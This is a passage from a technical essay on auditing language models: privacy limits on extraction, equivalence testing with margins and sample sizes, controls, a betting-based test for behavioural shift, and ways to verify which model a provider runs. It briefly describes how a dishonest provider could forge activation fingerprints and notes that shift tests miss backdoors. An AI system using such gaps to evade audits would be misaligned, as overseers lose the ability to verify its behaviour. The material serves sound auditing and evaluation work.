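The guarantee holds even against testers with unlimited computing power who can read the weights and know every other record. It also holds for each record separately, so it rules out the case where a hidden 1% of patients are fully exposed, unless ε or δ is large. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, no attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can have a true-positive rate above about 0.27%. Quantizing the model or training it further on other data doesn't weaken the guarantee.

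For extraction, the result depends on how predictable the text is. If an attacker could guess a text from prior knowledge with probability p0, then access to the model raises the chance of a correct guess to at most

e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p0) + δ.

The table gives the limits for δ = 0.

| ε | Limit on the advantage | Limit on extraction, p0 = 1 in a billion | Limit on extraction, p0 = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
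| 0.1 | 0.025 | 1.1 in a billion | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.7 in a billion | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 20 in a billion | 0.95 |

Differential privacy protects unpredictable secrets such as account numbers very well at these values of ε, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that it does not constrain extraction risk. They are right about predictable text. They also write that nobody can estimate p0 accurately for ordinary language, so a developer often can't turn ε into a concrete limit on extraction.

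Their formal proof compares the upper limits for the two risks, so it doesn't establish how high either risk is in any actual model. A simple example is more convincing. If a model already recites a poem and is "trained" on a new copy with a procedure that ignores the copy, ε is zero and no tester has any advantage, but the model still recites the poem.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the same secret appears in ten emails and each email is a record, the limit for the secret is calculated with 10ε instead of ε. An ε of 0.3 limits the advantage to 0.07 for one email, but only to 0.45 for all ten. Duan and colleagues raise a related problem with paraphrases. A sentence about a product launch can reveal the launch date even if those exact words were never in the training data.

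Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Enron emails with differential privacy, which made extraction harder. Lowering ε further brought only limited gains, especially for sequences of ten tokens. Short sequences are often easy to guess, so p0 may already be high. The guarantee also covered only the fine-tuning data, so it did not protect text that GPT-2 had learned before fine-tuning.

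## Designing and reporting a test that finds little difference

A developer who trains with differential privacy can calculate a limit on every tester's advantage. An evaluator with only black-box access has to estimate the advantage from a limited number of guesses, and can easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference", as medical researchers have long done.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they had only 100. The trial therefore had just a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by as much as doctors would care about. Identical treatments would also give a significant result about 5% of the time, so a non-significant result was practically no evidence either way. The researchers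 still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

This kind of mistake can delay a useful discovery. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, but the combined results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) criticise a later trial that called an operation ineffective even though its confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

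### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the systems differ by at least some margin m, and the evaluator needs enough data to reject this assumption. If p is the tester's true accuracy, the evaluator tests two hypotheses:

1. p is at most ½ − m.
2. p is at least ½ + m.

If the data reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that this tester's advantage is below m. This is the two one-sided tests (TOST) procedure. As *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains, its p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values, and the test passes exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The true accuracy can't be both too high and too low, so the chance of passing wrongly is still at most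 5%.

Both sides matter because a tester who is usually wrong has also detected a difference, like the interrogators who mistook GPT-4.5 for the human.

The difference between two systems can be statistically significant and still small enough for them to count as equivalent. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated the sound produced by two systems on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference in ratings was 0.002 to 0.229. It excludes zero but lies within the equivalence margin of 0.25, so the data support a real difference that is smaller than the researchers had decided would matter.

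### Choosing the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend entirely on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route text between specialised parts of the network. With a margin of 0.02 on the models' loss, 5 of 10 pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03 all 10 did. An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the data can therefore make almost any test pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margins at which its data would have passed, but rightly calls them exclusion bounds, because the data rule out larger effects without establishing equivalence.

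Researchers often justify a margin by the spread of their data. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations, and also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a main margin of 5 percentage points and checks 3 and 7. Reporting several margins makes the conclusion depend less on the choice of any one, but expressing a margin as a fraction of a standard deviation doesn't show what practical consequences a difference of that size would have.

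The evaluator can set the margin for a distinguishing advantage based on the intended use. A tester with an advantage of 0.02 on single answers would be right about 90% of the time after a majority vote over 1,000 independent answers. A margin of 0.02 might be acceptable for a copy that customers consult once, but not if a competitor can collect thousands of answers. Decisions such as refusals need their own margin, because a difference of one percentage point in the refusal rate means 10,000 more or fewer refusals per million requests.

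### How many trials

With n independent trials and an accuracy near one half, the standard error is 0.5/√n. If the tester is right exactly half the time, the 95% one-sided upper limit on its advantage is 1.645 · 0.5/√n. Setting this equal to 0.02 gives n = 1,691.

But 1,700 trials are far too few to plan for. The test would pass only if exactly 850 guesses were right, which happens about 2% of the time even when the systems are identical. To pass, the observed accuracy must differ from one half by less than the margin minus 1.645 standard errors. For identical systems, this happens 80% of the time if the remaining distance is 1.28 standard errors, so

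n = ((1.645 + 1.28) · 0.5/m)².

For a margin of 0.02, this is about 5,350 trials. The table gives the numbers for other margins and for a tester whose true advantage is half the margin.

| Margin | Upper limit equals the margin at exactly 50% accuracy | 80% chance of passing, true advantage zero | 80% chance of passing, true advantage half the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 68 | 215 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 270 | 860 | 2,470 |
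| 0.02 | 1,690 | 5,350 | 15,460 |
| 0.01 | 6,760 | 21,410 | 61,830 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many trials. If Hasan's classifiers were tested on about 400 answers, even a score of exactly 50%, the level of chance, could not have shown that the advantage was below 0.041.

### Comparing decisions on the same prompts

To compare refusal rates or accuracy, an evaluator can give both models the same prompts and compare the results on each one. Prompts on which the models agree add no noise to the comparison. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, used 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original to calculate that this paired test typically needs about a quarter as many prompts as a test that treats the two sets of results as independent.

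The published sample sizes need to be about 39% larger, though, because Singh uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 in the formula above. As a result, identical models have about a 60% chance of passing instead of the stated 80%.

One of Singh's examples compares two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 maths problems. Their accuracies differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12% of the results changed from right to wrong and 8.54% changed from wrong to right. Showing that the accuracies are within 2 percentage points would take 2,730 problems by his formula and about 3,780 with the correction.

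The two figures also correspond to testers with different information. A tester who saw only whether one answer was right would have an advantage of about 0.003. If each version always got the same problems right, a tester who also knew which problems those were would have an advantage of about 0.09. Singh recommends reporting the share of changed results, which he calls churn, alongside the difference in accuracy.

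Evaluators also need to finalize the scoring program before the test. In a small check on one model, Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from its output, and measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Several answers to one prompt

The sample sizes above assume independent trials. If a classifier recognises the model's answer to a prompt about tax law, it will probably recognise a second answer to that prompt too. Suppose the evaluator collects k answers to each of n prompts, and the correlation between the results of two guesses on the same prompt is ρ. The data are then worth about

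n·k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent trials. With 500 prompts, ten answers to each and ρ = 0.3, the 5,000 guesses are worth about 1,350. The upper limit on the advantage at 50% accuracy is then 0.022, not the 0.012 that a naive calculation would give. Even an unlimited number of answers to those 500 prompts would be worth no more than 1,667 trials.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the simplest approach is to use one answer per prompt. An evaluator with several answers per prompt can average the results for each prompt and calculate the standard error from the spread of these averages. If the prompts come from templates, the evaluator should average the results for each template instead, because two wordings of one request are hardly more independent than two answers to it.

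The right calculation also depends on what the claim covers. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim is only about those 500 prompts, collecting more answers to each prompt keeps making the estimate more precise. A claim about similar prompts in general needs a wider interval, because it also has to account for the choice of prompts.

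The correlation varies between tasks. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models were more consistent on each question but their scores varied more between questions, so repeating its questions would add less information.

### Controls

A positive control is a known difference that the test has to detect. Without one, a result near 50% may mean only that the classifier failed to train. The known difference should be about as large as the margin, since detecting a completely different model shows little about whether the test can detect small changes.

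An evaluator can make such a control by replacing a small share of one model's answers with another model's, as in the tests of partial substitution. If a fixed classifier has an advantage of 0.45 when all the answers are replaced, its advantage falls to 0.0225 when only 5% are replaced, and a test with 5,350 trials would detect this about 91% of the time. A quantized version of the model is a useful second control, because a classifier that can recognise another company's style may still miss the effects of rounding.

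A negative control compares a model with itself. An advantage there means something other than the model differs, such as the formatting or the prompt lists. The control also shows how much ordinary variation to expect. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same input in 1,000 runs, even though it always picked its most likely next token.

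*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* illustrates both kinds of control. The test detected that a model with a different type of router had a loss 0.033 lower than the best of the others, so it was sensitive to effects about as large as the 0.03 margin. Two copies of one design, trained with different random seeds, also differed significantly, by 0.013. An evaluator who compared only one copy of each design could mistake some of this variation for an effect of the design.

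### Choosing among testers

An evaluator should try several testers and choose among them using data kept separate from the final measurement. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation, recommends using a few items for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. It describes tuning on the final data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and for a margin of 0.02 the final set needs about 5,350 trials, whatever share of the data that is.

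Whether the evaluator must correct for testing several categories depends on the claim:

- To claim a difference in at least one of ten categories, the evaluator needs a stricter level for each test, such as 0.5% instead of 5%. Otherwise chance alone will often produce a difference somewhere.
- To claim equivalence in all ten, each category has to pass at the ordinary 5% level. No correction is necessary, because a single category with a real difference would already have at most a 5% chance of passing.

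The second claim is hard to establish because all ten categories must pass. If each has an 80% chance of passing and the results are independent, all ten will pass only about 11% of the time. With a margin of 0.02, raising the chance that all ten pass to 80% takes about 9,700 trials per category.

If a test computes a 95% upper limit on the advantage of each tester in a list, the largest of these limits is also a valid 95% upper limit for the strongest tester in the list. It is not a valid limit for testers outside the list.

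### More prompts and more effort

A test needs a different design if the tester chooses each prompt based on earlier answers. Each trial is then a whole session, with a fresh secret coin flip at the start and a single guess at the end. With 200 prompts per session, establishing a margin of 0.02 would take more than a million prompts, while a margin of 0.10 would take 215 sessions, or 43,000 prompts. The evaluator also has to clear the system's memory between sessions and stop changing the tester's strategy before the final measurement.

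Evaluators should report the advantage as a curve rather than a single number, measuring it with 1, 10 and 100 prompts per session and with classifiers trained on increasing amounts of data. If the advantage is still rising at the last point, a tester with more time or money would probably do better. A flat curve does not rule out a larger advantage, because a different tester or, as with Claude's watermark, a different kind of prompt could still reveal a difference.

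### A test that can stop early

A regulator who wants to know whether a certified model has changed can't always choose a sample size in advance. Checking an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, solve this problem with a test based on betting. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and chooses a tolerance ε, the largest change to ignore. Each round works like this:

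1. The auditor sends one prompt to the certified model and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity.
2. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier rounds, turns the scores b and b′ into bets between −½ and ½. Its training aims to make the bets for the two models as different as possible.
3. The auditor multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′))/e^ε.
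4. If the wealth reaches 20, the auditor reports a change. Otherwise the network trains on the new scores and the next round begins.

The distance between two models is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can achieve. If the distance is at most the tolerance ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks it. If the distance is greater than ε and the network learns well enough, the wealth eventually grows exponentially. For example, if its natural logarithm rises by an average of 0.01 per prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 prompts.

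Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models by further training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

They also trained Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks. With the tolerance set to the effect of changing the sampling settings, the test detected all five versions every time. The most toxic version, trained on tasks that included writing code descriptions and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than one deliberately trained to refuse less.

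In these tests, the auditor has to prove a change, so a test that never reaches 20 doesn't show that the change is within the tolerance. For example, Richter and colleagues compared the translations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B. The test didn't detect a difference in any of ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although the average quality score was 0.079 for Llama and 0.123 for Aya. They had set the tolerance to the effect of adding examples to Llama's prompt, which raised its score to 0.121. The real difference may have been within this generous tolerance, or 600 prompts may have been too few to detect a larger one.

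The tolerance is also hard to interpret because it is not on the same scale as a distinguishing advantage, and because the estimated distance between some models kept rising as the network trained on more data. The method detects changes only in the behaviour the auditor scores, and Richter and colleagues say it is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors.

### What current guidance asks for

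Official guidance covers much of this procedure. NAAIMES, whose ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US, recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of test items, reporting confidence intervals and checking automated judges against human ones. It also asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the sampling settings and any known quantization, and says it is best practice to fix the research plan before collecting data. But the guidance mainly concerns tests of ability and does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives evaluators no standard wording for a finding of little difference.

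In January 2026 NIST published draft recommendations for the same kind of automated test and invited comments. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, these preliminary, voluntary recommendations cover defining objectives, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

Singh proposes a stricter standard for claims of equivalence, which would require evaluators to state a margin, run a paired test, report churn, compare the sample size with the number required and publish the result for every item. He checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with item-level results for the tasks it relied on, so readers could not verify them. Singh doesn't say that any of the claims is false, and 16 is a small sample.

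### Wording the result

A report of a low advantage could follow this template:

> [Testers, with their training data and computing power] tried to tell [first system, version and settings] from [second system, version and settings], using [number] prompts per trial from [number and source of prompts]. Their accuracy was [estimate and interval], compared with a margin of [margin] fixed in advance. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of [size] and [did or did not] detect [positive control]. The result does not cover [exclusions].

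Suppose a company has distilled its medical assistant, Heron, into a cheaper model called Heron Mini. Both models and all the figures here are invented. The company's advertisement reads:

> Tests show no difference between Heron Mini and Heron, so hospitals can switch safely.

The evidence supports a longer statement:

> The best of five classifiers told Heron Mini 1.2 from Heron 3.0, run at the same settings, with 50.6% accuracy (90% interval 49.5–51.7%). We tested it on 6,000 random prompts from Heron's customers in July 2026, using one prompt per trial, and had set a margin of 2 percentage points in advance. We trained the classifiers on 40,000 other answers, using 30 hours on one graphics processor, and chose the best on separate data. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.018, and it detected a control in which another model wrote 5% of Heron's answers. In 400 further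 trials with 100 prompts each, accuracy was 58% (90% interval 54–62%). The result does not cover prompts chosen based on earlier answers, rare emergencies, or either model after an update.

The interval replaces "no difference" because the classifier's true advantage could be as high as 0.017. That is inside the margin, so the company can claim equivalence for this classifier on single answers. The detectable advantage of 0.018 is 2.8 standard errors, the multiple that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* uses. The control shows that the classifier had learned to recognise at least one real difference, which this calculation can't show.

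A report of the test should describe the classifiers and how they were trained, so that readers can judge whether someone with more data or computing power might distinguish the models better. It should give the models' version numbers and settings, because the company could change either model the next day. It should also say where the prompts came from, so that a children's hospital, for example, can see that it may need to repeat the test with its own prompts.

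An advantage of 0.01 on single answers would be compatible with both figures, although the result for 100 prompts may seem to contradict the other. Leaving out the 100-prompt result would suggest to readers that even a tester who sent many prompts could not tell the models apart.

The company can't replace "safely" with a weaker claim about safety, because the test measured only whether classifiers could tell the models apart. To support a claim about safety, the company would have to compare how often the models give wrong doses and how often they fail to recommend emergency care, with a separate margin for each.

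### Whether such a narrow claim is useful

Even with its qualifications, this statement is enough for some decisions. If a hospital manager wants to know whether staff will notice a change in ordinary answers, a trained classifier's failure to detect one on 6,000 similar prompts is good evidence that most won't. The company can also repeat the test after each update to see whether the result changes.

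The manager is right that the statement is not enough to make a decision about patient safety. The advertisement was no better evidence, since it rested on the same data. The manager can at least use the exclusions to work out what to ask for next, such as a separate test on emergencies. How much further evidence is worth collecting depends on how serious the possible harm is and how many people are exposed to it, as Altman and Bland argue about risks to public health.

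### Evidence beyond the answers

Testers can't settle some questions with any practical number of prompts, so they need a different kind of evidence. The table lists the main options for checking which model a provider runs.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | That a file matches the published model, and how it reacts to quantization or training | Whether the provider's API uses that file |
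| Shared random seeds | That the tokens fit the claimed model and settings | Requests that nobody checks |
| Fingerprints of internal activity | That the claimed model would process this text in this way | Whether the model wrote the text |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a secure processor has loaded | Flaws in the processor or the software |
| Proofs of computation | That the provider carried out the agreed calculation | Whether that calculation gives good answers |

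An auditor needs far less text with shared seeds than when comparing two sets of answers, as the API audits showed, and even less with fingerprints. A fingerprint is a compressed record of the model's internal values, which the provider sends with each answer and the auditor compares with a reference copy. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two tokens this way. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run the claimed model over it and send a perfect fingerprint. To check how the provider chose the words, the auditor also needs the seed.

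In hardware attestation, a secure processor signs a record of the software it has loaded. A customer can check the signature but has to trust the processor's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. It lets the provider prove mathematically that it ran the agreed model, without revealing the weights. These proofs are still too slow to be practical. For one system and a model with 13 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues cite figures of 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single step. An answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 41 days.

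These methods can make existing safety tests more useful, though none of them shows that a model behaves well. If an auditor has verified that an API runs exactly the same model as a reference copy, with the same settings and hidden instructions, the results of any test on the copy also apply to the API. The auditor then doesn't have to repeat expensive searches for rare failures on every provider's API.
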